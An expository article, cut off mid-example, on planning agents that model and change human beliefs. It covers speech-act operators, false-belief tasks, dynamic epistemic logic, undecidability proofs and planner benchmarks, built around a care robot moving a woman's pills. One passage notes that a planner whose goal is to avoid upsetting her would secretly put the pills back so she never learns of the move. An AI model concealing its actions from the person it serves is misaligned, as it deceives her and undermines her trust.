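# Planning agents that model the effects of their actions on human mental states

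## What it means to plan over another person's mind

A planning agent is a program or robot that works out a sequence of actions before it acts. Most planning agents reason only about the physical world, such as where objects are, which doors are open and how much battery remains. Some also model what a person believes, feels and intends. They predict how their own actions will change these mental states and use those predictions to choose what to do. A care robot that tells its user where the medicine has gone can work this way, and so can a program that answers a railway enquiry by working out which fact the caller lacks.

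The subject combines automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, with the study of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behaviour. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979), an early and influential example, treats sentences as actions that affect what the listener believes. When researchers in this field say that a robot "believes" something, they mean only that its stored model of the world contains it.

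### Planning when every effect is physical

Suppose a care robot looks after the flat of a woman called Ana, and its task is to keep her pills in the kitchen cabinet. At the moment the pills are in a drawer, the cabinet is shut and the robot is in the hall. Such a list of facts is a *state*. An *action* turns one state into another, and the designer describes it by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and its *effects*, the facts that it changes:

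```
MOVE(pills, drawer, cabinet)
precondition: robot in kitchen; pills in drawer; cabinet open
effect:       pills in cabinet; pills no longer in drawer
```

A *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet, here "pills in cabinet". A *plan* is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) defines a plan as a series of actions leading from a first world to a last one, where each action's preconditions hold in the world that the previous action produced.

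A planner can find such a series of actions by working backwards from the goal. MOVE achieves the goal, but it requires the cabinet to be open and the robot to be in the kitchen. Opening the cabinet meets the first precondition, but also requires the robot to be in the kitchen. Going to the kitchen has no unmet preconditions, so the search stops. The plan is to go to the kitchen, open the cabinet, and move the pills.

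A planner has to infer that MOVE leaves the colour of the walls unchanged, even though the action's description doesn't mention the walls. Cohen and Perrault give the example that telephoning someone does not change the height of the Eiffel Tower. Listing everything an action leaves unchanged would be endless, a difficulty known as the frame problem. STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, avoided it by assuming that everything stays the same unless an action's effects change it, directly or by implication. Cohen and Perrault's approach relies on the same assumption.

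### When some of the effects are in a person's head

Suppose Ana put the pills in the drawer this morning and has gone out. The state now needs another entry, "Ana believes that the pills are in the drawer." Planning researchers call a property whose value can change over time a fluent, and this one is a mental fluent because it describes a person's mind. If the robot carries out its plan, MOVE changes the location of the pills and, by the STRIPS assumption, leaves Ana's belief unchanged. Her belief is then false because she missed the change. To represent this correctly, the planner only has to store the location of the pills and Ana's belief about it as separate entries.

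The description of MOVE is now correct only while Ana is out. If she is in the kitchen watching, the same movement also changes her belief. So the designer has to make the effect conditional on what she can see, and the robot has to keep track of what she can see. Checking the result is also harder. A camera can confirm that the pills are in the cabinet, but no sensor can measure what Ana thinks, so the robot has to infer it from what she says and does. If it infers wrongly, it may not find out until she looks for the pills in the wrong place.

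The Sally-Anne task from developmental psychology has this structure. In the version that Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. A child who has followed the story must predict where Sally will look when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used the task to test whether autistic children attribute beliefs to other people, with a puppet-play method taken from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Children generally pass by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994). Leslie also credits David Premack and Guy Woodruff with coining the term "theory of mind" in 1978.

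The belief has to be false because, when it is true, an observer can often get the right answer without thinking about minds at all. Bloom and German (2000) describe an observer who knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone searching for food. The observer may expect the searcher to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Similarly, before the robot moves the pills, a program that tracks only the pills and a program that tracks Ana's beliefs both predict that she will go to the drawer. Afterwards, only the program that tracks her beliefs predicts correctly.

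Belief alone does not predict behaviour, though. As Leslie points out, a correct answer about Sally must account for her desire for the marble as well as her belief about where it is. If Ana does not want to take her pills tonight, she will not go to the drawer for them, even if she falsely believes they are there.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism* illustrates the distinction with the Sally-Anne story. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" attributes a first-order belief, which is about the world, while "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" attributes a second-order belief, which is about someone else's belief. When Ana finds the drawer empty, her interpretation depends on what she thinks the robot believed. She will see its silence as concealment if she thinks it knew where the pills were, but will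 wonder who else has been in the flat if she thinks it knew nothing.

How many levels of nested belief an agent needs depends on what it is doing. Cohen and Perrault count the planner's own belief as one level. On that count, an agent needs two levels to represent a disagreement and three to lie successfully, since a liar has to keep track of what the victim thinks the liar believes. A victim who sees through the lie needs four. Cohen and Perrault saw no upper limit in principle, but in practice people seem to need few levels. Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, report that a study of recorded dialogues found no exchange that needed more than two, and that other researchers got similar results from conversations in which one person guides another along a route on a map. People giving directions have little reason to deceive each other, so these results are better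 evidence about helpful talk than about lying.

### Utterances as actions with effects on beliefs

The robot can move pills, but it can also talk. The philosopher J. L. Austin had argued in 1962 that to speak is to act, and had separated what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as informing or requesting, from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as convincing or frightening. Traum, in *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, credits Bertram Bruce with the first attempt to connect this theory to computer planning. Cohen and Perrault then wrote out individual speech acts as operators, meaning formal descriptions of actions of the same kind as MOVE. With their notation put into words, the operator for informing reads:

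```
INFORM(speaker, hearer, P)
precondition: speaker believes P
              speaker believes that speaker wants to do this INFORM
effect:       hearer believes that speaker believes P
```

Let the speaker be the robot, the hearer Ana, and P the statement that the pills are in the cabinet. Once the robot has spoken, Ana believes that the robot believes that the pills are in the cabinet. That is the whole effect. She may still think that the robot is mistaken, and Cohen and Perrault stopped there on purpose: a hearer who refuses to believe a statement has been informed all the same. To get as far as Ana's own belief they added a separate step:

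```
CONVINCE(speaker, hearer, P)
precondition: hearer believes that speaker believes P
effect:       hearer believes P
```

The planner can now work backwards from the goal "Ana believes P" just as it did from "pills in cabinet". CONVINCE achieves the goal, INFORM achieves the precondition of CONVINCE, and the robot's own belief in P satisfies the precondition of INFORM.

CONVINCE makes persuasion too easy, because every hearer comes to believe whatever a speaker seems to believe. Cohen and Perrault acknowledged that its precondition was not sufficient, and that a better one might require the hearer to know the speaker's reasons. They noted in a footnote that a liar who has persuaded someone of P can notice that this person now believes P, apply CONVINCE with the roles reversed, and end up believing the lie.

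In Perrault and Allen's version of the operator, the effect of INFORM is that the hearer knows P. An extra act called DECIDE TO BELIEVE, which they admitted was simplistic, brings about this knowledge. McEleney (2006) objects in *Speech act theory* that a fixed list of effects ignores the hearer's freedom to reject what the speaker tells them. On this view, even Cohen and Perrault's weaker effect is too strong, because a hearer who suspects insincerity will not conclude that the speaker believes P.

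In Lee and Wilks's system, a hearer adopts a speaker's belief only if the hearer considers the speaker trustworthy and does not already believe the opposite. The trust condition is an obvious improvement, but the second condition causes trouble here because Ana already believes the opposite, that the pills are in the drawer. Lee and Wilks define a special act of correction for a speaker who knows that the hearer is wrong, but their acceptance rule, as written, would still keep Ana from changing her mind. Traum finds a related gap in a later theory of Perrault's, which could add new beliefs but had no serious way to revise old ones, the capability a robot needs most when it deals with false beliefs.

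A planner also has to handle a hearer who accepts only part of what it says. In an example from *Towards a Principled Representation of Discourse Plans* (Young, Moore and Pollack, 1994), Sharon tells Harry that a politician will vote against a trade agreement. Her reason is that the politician is an ally of the unions, and her evidence for that is that the politician's district is industrial. If Harry doubts only that the district is industrial, Sharon has to defend that claim or find another argument. If he adds that the politician is certainly pro-union, Sharon can drop the claim about the district, since she made it only to establish a point he already accepts. To tell these replies apart, a program has to record which intended effects serve which others, and which effects are only by-products.

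The same method works for questions. Asking is requesting that someone inform you, so Cohen and Perrault could build "Where is Mary?" from a REQUEST and a variant of INFORM. To plan this question, the planner has to represent that Joe knows where Mary is without knowing where she is itself. Perrault and Allen then reasoned in the opposite direction, from an observed utterance to the plan behind it, and tested this approach with a program that played an information clerk at a railway station. In an example that Traum uses, someone asks such a clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" This is literally a yes-or-no question, but a clerk who works out why the person is asking will give the time.

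None of these operators represents feelings. Cohen and Perrault note that people plan what they say to affect their listeners' beliefs, goals and emotional states, but they set feelings and obligations aside to keep the problem manageable. Perrault and Allen do the same. Such a planner can predict that Ana will learn where her pills are, but not that she will be cross about it.

### Ana's pills

When Ana comes home, the robot has already moved her pills from the drawer to the cabinet. She wants to take one this evening, generally trusts the robot, and dislikes finding her things out of place. The robot can say nothing, tell her what it did, or put the pills back before she reaches the kitchen.

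| Plan | The world | Ana's belief | Ana's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Pills stay in the cabinet | She still thinks they are in the drawer, which is false | Calm until she opens the drawer, then worry, and annoyance if she works out who moved them |
| Tell her | Pills stay in the cabinet | If she accepts what the robot says, she thinks they are in the cabinet, which is true; she also learns that the robot moved them | Perhaps some annoyance at the move, but no fright at an empty drawer |
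| Put them back | Pills return to the drawer | She still thinks they are in the drawer, which is now true | No change, provided she does not see the robot do it |

The entries about feelings are assumptions about Ana, and another person might react quite differently.

A planner whose only goal is "pills in cabinet" will say nothing to Ana, because the goal already holds and the planner takes no account of her fright at the drawer. Suppose the designer adds a second goal, that Ana should have a true belief about where her pills are. Putting the pills back would make her belief true but undo the first goal, whereas telling her where they are satisfies both. If the designer instead makes the only goal that Ana should not be upset tonight, putting the pills back looks best, and she never finds out that the robot rearranges her medicine while she is out.

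### Three tasks and five approaches

An agent that makes this choice has to represent Ana's beliefs, such as her belief that the pills are in the drawer, predict how each available action would change them, and choose among the actions. Cohen and Perrault's system represents beliefs as formulas, predicts changes from lists of each action's effects, and chooses actions by backward search. A system can do one of these tasks well and another badly. A robot may record Ana's belief correctly but wrongly expect a note on the kitchen table to change it, and a robot that foresees every consequence may still pursue a goal that Ana would object to.

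Later researchers have gone about these jobs in five main ways, which differ most in how they represent the person. Dynamic epistemic logic describes Ana's belief by the possible worlds she has not ruled out, and treats each action as transforming them. Belief-base approaches store a finite list of the statements she explicitly holds, and plan changes to the list in order to change what she intends to do. Appraisal theory represents emotions as combinations of a person's evaluations of a situation, such as whether it serves their goals and who is responsible for it. Probabilistic models treat beliefs and desires as hidden variables and estimate them from behaviour. For example, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, assumes that people plan more or less rationally and infers their thoughts from their actions. Language models can generate a sentence to say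 to Ana without a separate record of what she believes, which leaves open whether they are capable of planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model of someone's mind to plan interventions on it.

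## Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

A robot that does not know which of two post offices has a parcel can represent its uncertainty as a set of two alternatives, one for each office. Epistemic planning, in which states and goals include what agents know or believe, represents every agent's uncertainty this way. The robot can describe its own state of mind by the situations it cannot rule out, and Ana's by the situations she cannot rule out. If it is also unsure about Ana's state of mind, it needs several alternatives for that too, and some of them will include her uncertainty about the robot.

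*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office, wrap it and keep it secret. His goal is partly physical, because the present should be at home and wrapped, and partly about his daughter's knowledge, because she should not know that he has it. If she is at home, she will see him wrap it there, so the only plan that works is to wrap it at the post office.

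Cohen and Perrault's operators could also produce plans about beliefs, but the designer had to specify whose beliefs each speech act changed and at what level of nesting. Supporters of dynamic epistemic logic argue that one rule can work out these changes for every action. The designer states what might be happening and who can tell the possibilities apart, and the rule computes what everyone then believes about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, describe the result as planning with arbitrary levels of theory of mind.

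### Worlds and arrows

A possible world settles every fact that the designer has chosen to represent. For Ana's pills one fact is enough. Call it `drawer`: it is true when the pills are in the drawer and false when they are in the cabinet. A *Kripke model*, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, has three components:

```
W         a finite, non-empty set of worlds
V(w)      the facts that are true in world w
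w →i v    an arrow for agent i: if w were the actual world,
          i would consider v possible
```

An *epistemic state* is a Kripke model together with a choice of one world as the actual one. The language for describing it contains the facts, the words "not" and "and", and an operator B for each agent, so that B_Ana φ means "Ana believes φ". Four clauses fix when a statement is true at a world w:

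```
p          is true at w  if p is in V(w)
not φ      is true at w  if φ is not true at w
φ and ψ    is true at w  if φ and ψ are both true at w
B_i φ      is true at w  if φ is true at every world v with w →i v
```

By the last clause, Ana believes whatever holds in all the worlds her arrows reach. If they reach one world where the pills are in the drawer and another where they are in the cabinet, she has no belief either way. The robot believes that Ana believes whatever holds in all the worlds reached by following the robot's arrows and then hers.

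Many treatments require each agent's arrows to form an equivalence relation, which implies that everyone considers the actual world possible. This suits knowledge but excludes false belief, because if Ana's arrows lead back to the actual world, anything she believes must be true there. Bolander and Charrier's survey therefore puts no general condition on the arrows.

### The unseen move, step by step

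This morning Ana put the pills in the drawer, and the robot saw her do it. One world, w, is enough to represent this. `drawer` is true in w, and both agents have an arrow from w to itself. So each believes that the pills are in the drawer, and each believes that the other believes it.

Ana goes out and the robot moves the pills. Dynamic epistemic logic represents an action by an *event model*, which has the same shape as a Kripke model but contains events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition and a postcondition, as in ordinary planning, and the arrows show which events an agent considers possible when a given event occurs. The unseen move has two events:

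```
MOVE (actual)   precondition:  drawer
                postcondition: drawer becomes false
                arrows:        robot → MOVE,  Ana → NOTHING

NOTHING         precondition:  none
                postcondition: none
                arrows:        robot → NOTHING,  Ana → NOTHING
```

Ana's arrow from MOVE to NOTHING expresses that when the robot moves the pills, she takes it that nothing has happened. The *product update* combines the old state with the event model to produce the new state:

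```
worlds:  every pair (w, e) such that the precondition of e is true at w
arrows:  (w, e) →i (v, f)  if  w →i v  and  e →i f
facts:   those of w, changed by the postcondition of e
actual:  the pair of the actual world and the actual event
```

Both events can occur in w, so the new state has two worlds:

```
(w, MOVE)      actual   pills in cabinet   robot → itself   Ana → (w, NOTHING)
(w, NOTHING)            pills in drawer    robot → itself   Ana → itself
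```

From the actual world, Ana's only arrow leads to the world where the pills are in the drawer, so she wrongly believes that they are there. The robot's arrow leads back to the actual world, so it believes that the pills are in the cabinet and that Ana thinks they are in the drawer. Following Ana's arrow and then the robot's leads to the drawer world again, which means Ana believes that the robot also thinks the pills are in the drawer. These beliefs all follow from the arrows, so the designer did not have to write them down separately.

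If Ana had been watching, her arrow from MOVE would lead to MOVE, and she would have learned the new position. A designer can cover both cases with one description by adding a condition that the arrow leads to NOTHING if Ana is not in the kitchen. Bolander uses such conditions for the wrapping of the present. He also warns that designing event models is difficult for actions that only some people observe. Even a private phone call needs events for each possible answer and another event for the people who do not know that the call took place.

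### From updates to plans

Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen formulated the planning problem for this logic in 2011. A task consists of an initial epistemic state, a finite set of actions given as event models, and a goal formula. A solution is a sequence of these actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal formula. In Ana's case, the initial state could be the two-world state above, and the goal could be "the pills are not in the drawer, and Ana believes that they are not in the drawer".

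A fixed sequence of actions is often wasteful when the robot can learn something on the way. Suppose it does not know whether Ana has already looked in the drawer. Bolander's model of asking a question has three events, "yes", "no" and "I don't know", which the asker can tell apart. The robot has to plan for all three, but it will know which one occurred after it asks. It can therefore plan with a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state that may arise. A policy must assign the same action to any two states that the robot cannot tell apart, because the robot would not know which of two different actions to take.

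### What happens when she hears the truth

The robot now tells Ana that the pills are in the cabinet. The standard model of a true statement that everyone hears is the *public announcement*. It has a single event, whose precondition is the statement, and it changes no physical fact, so the update keeps the worlds where the statement is true and deletes the others. This works well for a hearer who is merely ignorant. If Ana had considered both positions possible, the announcement would have deleted the drawer world, and she would have believed the pills were in the cabinet.

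But Ana considers only the drawer world possible, and the announcement deletes it. The cabinet world remains, with no arrows for her. She believes φ if φ is true in every world that her arrows reach. Since they reach none, by this definition she now believes every φ, including that the pills are in the cabinet, that they are in the drawer, and that they are in neither place.

A planner would count this as success, because the goal is only that Ana believe the pills are not in the drawer, and formally she does. Later actions cannot repair this, because the product update gives Ana an arrow only where she already had one.

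This kind of collapse can also occur when the announcement is about a belief rather than a physical fact. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, a 2023 paper, describes a number puzzle in which one agent starts with a false assumption. A public announcement about the other agent's belief leaves the first agent believing a contradiction. The paper treats this contradiction as the trigger for the agent to revise its initial assumption.

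### Ranking worlds by plausibility

A more common remedy changes the definition of belief. According to *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), which is about the related problem of how an agent gives up a belief, the "standard diagnosis" is that the logic needs a richer view of beliefs. A *plausibility model* provides one by ranking the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of lying in this logic, an agent knows what is true in all the worlds it cannot distinguish from the actual one, and believes what is true in the most plausible of them.

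Event models get a ranking too. When Ana is out, she cannot tell whether the robot is moving her pills, but she finds it more plausible that nothing is happening. After the unseen move, both worlds are therefore within her range:

| | Worlds Ana cannot rule out, most plausible first | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| After the unseen move | drawer, cabinet | The pills are in the drawer |
| After an announcement that deletes worlds | cabinet | The pills are in the cabinet |
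| After an announcement that only reorders them | cabinet, drawer | The pills are in the cabinet |

Her belief is still false, but the model now includes the true world as a possibility she thinks unlikely. When the announcement deletes the drawer world, only the cabinet world remains, and she changes her mind.

The last row shows a gentler operation, *radical upgrade*. *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2010) contrasts it with public announcement, which removes the worlds where the statement is false. Radical upgrade keeps those worlds but makes every world where the statement is true more plausible than every world where it is false, leaving the order within each group unchanged. Removing worlds suits a speaker who cannot be mistaken, because the hearer cannot restore them later. After a radical upgrade, Ana can still return to her old opinion if she finds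 the cabinet empty and the robot admits its mistake.

Ranking the worlds lets a hearer revise her beliefs, an ability that Traum found missing from Perrault's later theory. The designer still has to decide whether Ana trusts the robot. A radical upgrade makes her accept whatever it tells her, much as CONVINCE did, so the designer has to choose a different operation for a suspicious hearer.

The designer also has to supply the ranking. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses a logic of this family because such logics allow for false beliefs and their revision. The paper notes that the model encodes in advance what each agent would believe given various pieces of news. Ana's reaction to hearing about the cabinet is therefore in the model before anyone tells her. If the designer never allowed for someone moving her pills while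 she is out, the cabinet world is missing from her range and the collapse returns.

Planners can work directly with plausibility models. *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) gives a framework for doing this and algorithms for computing plans. Actions in this framework can change physical facts as well as beliefs.

### Why no program can solve every task

An ordinary planning task has finitely many states. Ten facts that can each be true or false give 1,024 states, and a planner that has examined all of them without reaching the goal can report that no plan exists. The number of epistemic states has no such limit, because the same physical situation can occur in many worlds that differ only in who believes what.

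Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with two generals who must attack at the same time and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The model starts with two worlds because the second general does not know whether the first has decided to attack at dawn. When the messenger gets through, the second general learns of the decision, but the first cannot tell whether the message arrived, so the model has three worlds. If the second general's confirmation also gets through, there are four, because he does not know that it arrived. Each further delivery adds a world and another level of "he knows that I know", without end.

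The *plan existence problem* is to determine whether a given task has a solution. It is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every task, because an unlimited supply of worlds can serve as a computer's memory. Bolander and Andersen proved this in 2011 by encoding a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In 2013 Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed that the problem remains undecidable even if no action changes a physical fact.

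A proof from 2018 by Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and François Schwarzentruber, which Bolander and colleagues retell, shows how such an encoding works. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a symbol. At every step, each cell takes a new symbol that depends on its old one and on those of its two neighbours. Some automata of this kind can carry out any computation, including one with 18 symbols. The encoding has these parts:

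- Each world represents a cell. Five facts, true or false in that world, spell out its symbol, which is enough because five facts allow 32 combinations.
- The worlds form a chain, linked alternately by the arrows of agent *a* and agent *b*. A sixth fact is true in every other world, so that a formula can tell left from right.
- One action performs a step of the computation. Its postconditions set the facts in each world according to what *a* and *b* consider possible there, which amounts to reading the neighbouring cells. It also adds two worlds at each end, so that the row never runs out of space.
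- Two further actions shift the row left or right, and the goal formula is true when a pattern that marks the end of the computation reaches the actual world.

A plan for this task exists exactly when the computation halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a computation halts, so no program can decide plan existence either. The proof needs only two agents, three actions and six facts, and it varies only the initial state while the actions and goal stay the same.

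The difficulty depends on what the actions' preconditions and postconditions may refer to. The *modal depth* of a formula is the number of belief operators nested inside one another. For example, "the pills are in the drawer" has depth 0, "Ana believes that the pills are in the drawer" has depth 1, and "the robot believes that Ana believes that the pills are in the drawer" has depth 2. By 2020, researchers had settled every combination of depths for preconditions and postconditions except one, in which preconditions have depth at most 1 and actions change no physical facts.

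*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, April 2026) settled this last case. The proof encodes Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle in which the player has several kinds of domino, each with one string of digits on the top and another on the bottom, and must lay out a row in which the top and bottom read the same. For example, a domino with 0 over 01 followed by one with 10 over 0 gives 010 on both lines. No program can decide for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

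In the encoding, two chains of worlds branch off from a starting world, one for the top line and one for the bottom. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a domino by lengthening both chains. A special action ends this stage, and each later action removes the last digit from both chains, provided the two digits match. The plan succeeds if it can prune both chains back to the starting world. Because preconditions of depth 1 can refer only to worlds one arrow away, every step has to work locally, which made the case hard. Achilleos proves the result for two or more agents, whatever logic their beliefs obey. With a single agent, the problem is decidable if the agent always knows what it does not know, and undecidable under several weaker assumptions.

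### Which tasks remain solvable

A class of tasks can be undecidable even if many tasks in it are easy. If a plan exists, a program that tries all sequences in order of length will eventually find it. If none exists, the program may search forever. The survey by Bolander and colleagues describes which restrictions avoid this, and the table adds Achilleos's result. An action is *separable* if no two of its events can occur in the same world, so worlds never split and the model never grows.

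| Actions allowed | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Separable, with no change to physical facts (for example public announcements) | NP-complete |
| Separable, with changes to physical facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions about physical facts only, with no change to them | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions and postconditions about physical facts only | Decidable, but the known algorithms can be extremely slow |
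| Preconditions of depth 1, with no change to physical facts | Undecidable |
| Preconditions of depth 1, with changes to physical facts | Undecidable |
| Any actions, but a fixed limit on the length of the plan | PSPACE-complete |

A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems need only a reasonable amount of memory but may take a very long time to solve. Classical planning is already PSPACE-complete, so in several of these classes reasoning about minds does not make the worst case harder.

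The problem in the fourth row is decidable even though the models can grow without limit. When conditions mention only physical facts, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can recognise the possible histories of events. One can then construct an automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal, and check whether it accepts any.

Ana's case shows how narrow these classes are. The robot's unseen move is not separable, because both MOVE and NOTHING can occur in the initial world, which splits it into what happened and what she thinks happened. The move's preconditions are purely physical, though, so it belongs to the fourth row. If the robot also makes announcements, but only ones it believes, these need a precondition of depth 1. Such public announcements are in the first row on their own, but Bolander and colleagues prove that adding them to purely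 physical actions makes the problem undecidable. Unseen moves make the model grow, while sincere announcements make the conditions more complex. A robot that can do both has both kinds of action in this undecidable class, even if telling Ana about her pills takes one step.

Limiting plan length is probably the easiest solution for a household robot, which has little use for a plan of a thousand actions. The limit guarantees an answer in principle, but the search can still be far too slow.

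### Planning with less than the full logic

Some planners avoid the problem by representing less. Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner allow physical actions that everyone observes, public announcements, and sensing actions whose result only some agents learn. For example, Ana may see the robot look into the drawer without seeing what it finds. Bolander and colleagues explain that all these actions are separable, and that a program can translate such a task into a classical planning task of moderate size.

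These actions never give anyone a false belief. Everyone always considers the event that actually occurs possible, so anyone who considered the actual world possible before the action still does afterwards. The approach therefore suits a robot that has to find out or pass on missing information. It cannot express that the robot moved the pills while Ana was out, without her suspecting it.

Christian Muise and co-authors instead translate beliefs into ordinary facts. "Ana believes that the pills are in the drawer" becomes a separate entry in the state, and moving the pills changes it only if she is watching. This makes a false belief easy to correct, since the planner just deletes one entry and adds another. Any classical planner can do the search.

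The translated task can be exponentially larger than the original. In a household of one robot and three people, with ten facts that each of them may believe to be true or false, there are 80 possible beliefs about the world, 320 beliefs about those beliefs, and 1,280 at the next level. A list of this kind also has no entry for the belief that the pills are in either the drawer or the cabinet when the person doesn't know which, whereas a set of possible worlds can easily represent it.

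A planner can also derive beliefs from a record of what each person was in a position to see. Ana saw the pills in the drawer when she was in the kitchen this morning and has not seen them since, so the planner takes her to believe that they are still there. The designer then does not have to specify how each action affects each person's beliefs. To model what Ana thinks the robot believes, the planner uses only the robot's observations that Ana witnessed. This method works well for objects in rooms, but it assumes that people remember what they saw, and it needs additions to cover what they hear from others or work out for themselves.

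### How fast the planners are

Only a few planners handle the unrestricted logic. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) tested one called deep in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*. They note that with 10 actions to choose from and plans of 25 steps, a planner could face 10²⁵ states, although plans for the standard test problems are usually shorter. Classical planners cope with such numbers by using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to examine promising states first, but good heuristics for epistemic states are scarce.

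Briglia and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict a state's distance to the nearest goal, using the state's worlds and arrows as input. To produce training data, their program explored part of the search space of some sample problems and recorded this distance for each state. During planning, deep adds the prediction to the number of actions already taken and continues from the state with the lowest total. The planner solved 75 of 79 problems this way, but only 49 when it didn't count the actions already taken.

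On 66 problems that the network had not seen in training, they compared this method with blind search, which examines all shorter plans before longer ones. Each attempt had a limit of 600 seconds. The figures for states and times are averages that leave out the lowest and highest quarters, and they cover only problems that both methods solved. The letters are the labels of three of the six problem families:

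| Problems | With the network | Blind search |
|---|---|---|
| CC (18) | 18 solved; 65 states; 1.0 s | 18 solved; 610 states; 1.6 s |
| GR (12) | 8 solved; 157 states; 6.5 s | 10 solved; 448 states; 5.1 s |
| SR (6) | 5 solved; 6,188 states; 38 s | 5 solved; 7,918 states; 42 s |
| All six families (66) | 59 solved; 64 states; 1.0 s | 61 solved; 242 states; 0.9 s |

The network reduced the number of states that the planner examined by about three quarters, but it saved no time overall and solved two fewer problems. Briglia and colleagues attribute the lack of time savings mainly to their implementation, which evaluates states one at a time instead of in batches. A network trained on only two of the families performed less well on others. It solved as many problems as blind search, 55 of 59, and examined fewer states, but took about three times as long. It did better against four older heuristics,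 solving 64 of 75 problems while they solved between 37 and 62.

The plans in these tests were typically six or seven actions long. A robot could usually find such a plan in about a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. In the SR family it would need over half a minute, and Ana would have opened the drawer by then. On a few problems, neither method found a plan within ten minutes. Slow search is therefore a more pressing obstacle than undecidability for a robot in a flat.

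### People who miss conclusions, and feelings without structure

One objection is to the definition of belief itself, so faster planners would not address it. In the model, Ana believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. Suppose she believes that she took a pill at two o'clock, that she has to wait eight hours before the next one, and that it is now nine. It is too early for another pill in every world that fits these beliefs, so in the model she believes that it is too early, even though the real Ana may not have done the sum.

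A reminder has no effect on such a person. If the robot announces that it is too early, the announcement deletes none of the worlds that Ana considers possible, so her beliefs about her medicine don't change. A planner that relies on this model therefore has no reason to remind her, or to explain anything that follows from what she already believes, even though reminders and explanations are a large part of what a care robot is for.

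One defence of the assumption that people draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs is that all models simplify, and that many tasks involve only inferences too short for anyone to miss. To predict that Ana will go to the drawer, the robot needs only her belief about the pills and her wish to take one. The assumption also suits the planner itself, which should draw every conclusion it can. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) relaxes the assumption in one respect by limiting the depth of reasoning, which fits the evidence that people rarely need more than two levels of nested belief. But a limit on nesting would not help with the pills, because Ana's mistake involves no beliefs about beliefs. Belief bases can leave out a conclusion until the person has drawn it.

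The language has facts, "not", "and" and belief operators, so it can treat a feeling such as "Ana is annoyed" only as one more fact, with the same status as "the cabinet is open". The logic can then represent that Ana is annoyed and the robot doesn't know it, or that she wrongly thinks it knows. But it doesn't connect the annoyance to its cause, so it allows a world in which Ana is annoyed with the robot for moving her pills while believing that they never moved.

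The designer can add the connection by hand, with a postcondition that makes `annoyed` true if Ana believes that the robot moved her pills. Each emotion and each way of causing it needs another such rule. A postcondition that depends on what Ana believes also has modal depth 1, and Bolander and colleagues show that postconditions of depth 1 make plan existence undecidable even when every precondition is purely physical. Logics of emotion instead build each emotion from beliefs and goals, so a description of Ana's annoyance includes the reasons for it.

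## Robots that plan around what a partner believes

A robot that shares a task with a person needs to track what she believes, even if it isn't trying to change her beliefs, because they determine what she will do next. Suppose Ana and her robot are cooking, and the robot seasons the vegetables while she fetches spices from the pantry. Seasoned vegetables look much like unseasoned ones, so Ana may come back thinking they still need seasoning and not serve them, even though dinner is ready.

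*Human-aware task planning* takes such reactions into account. The robot makes a joint plan, choosing its own actions and predicting the human's, which it cannot control. In the example where the robot moved Ana's pills, the designer could make her true belief a goal in itself. But in a joint plan, a belief usually matters only as a condition for someone's next step, so the robot can leave a false belief uncorrected if nothing in the task depends on it.

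### Two tables and two boxes

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) uses a task with coloured cubes. A red cube and a yellow cube lie on the main table next to two boxes, and a white cube lies on another table. The red and yellow cubes must end up in one box and the white cube in the other, but it doesn't matter which box holds which. Only the human can walk between the tables.

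With Ana as the human partner, the robot can keep working while she fetches the white cube. When she returns, she needs to know which box it has used. She can look if the boxes are transparent, but if they are opaque she has to find out from the robot.

The planner keeps three sets of beliefs: the robot's own, which count as the truth, Ana's, and those that Ana attributes to the robot. Each set comes with a *task network*, which breaks the remaining work into steps. The planner needs the third set because Ana uses those beliefs to guess what the robot is doing when she can't see it. It assumes that she is right about the robot's abilities and its task, and can be wrong only about facts. It also assumes that she attributes her own beliefs to the robot, so she never thinks that the robot is mistaken.

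In the simplest version there is no yellow cube and the boxes are opaque. The plan then unfolds as follows:

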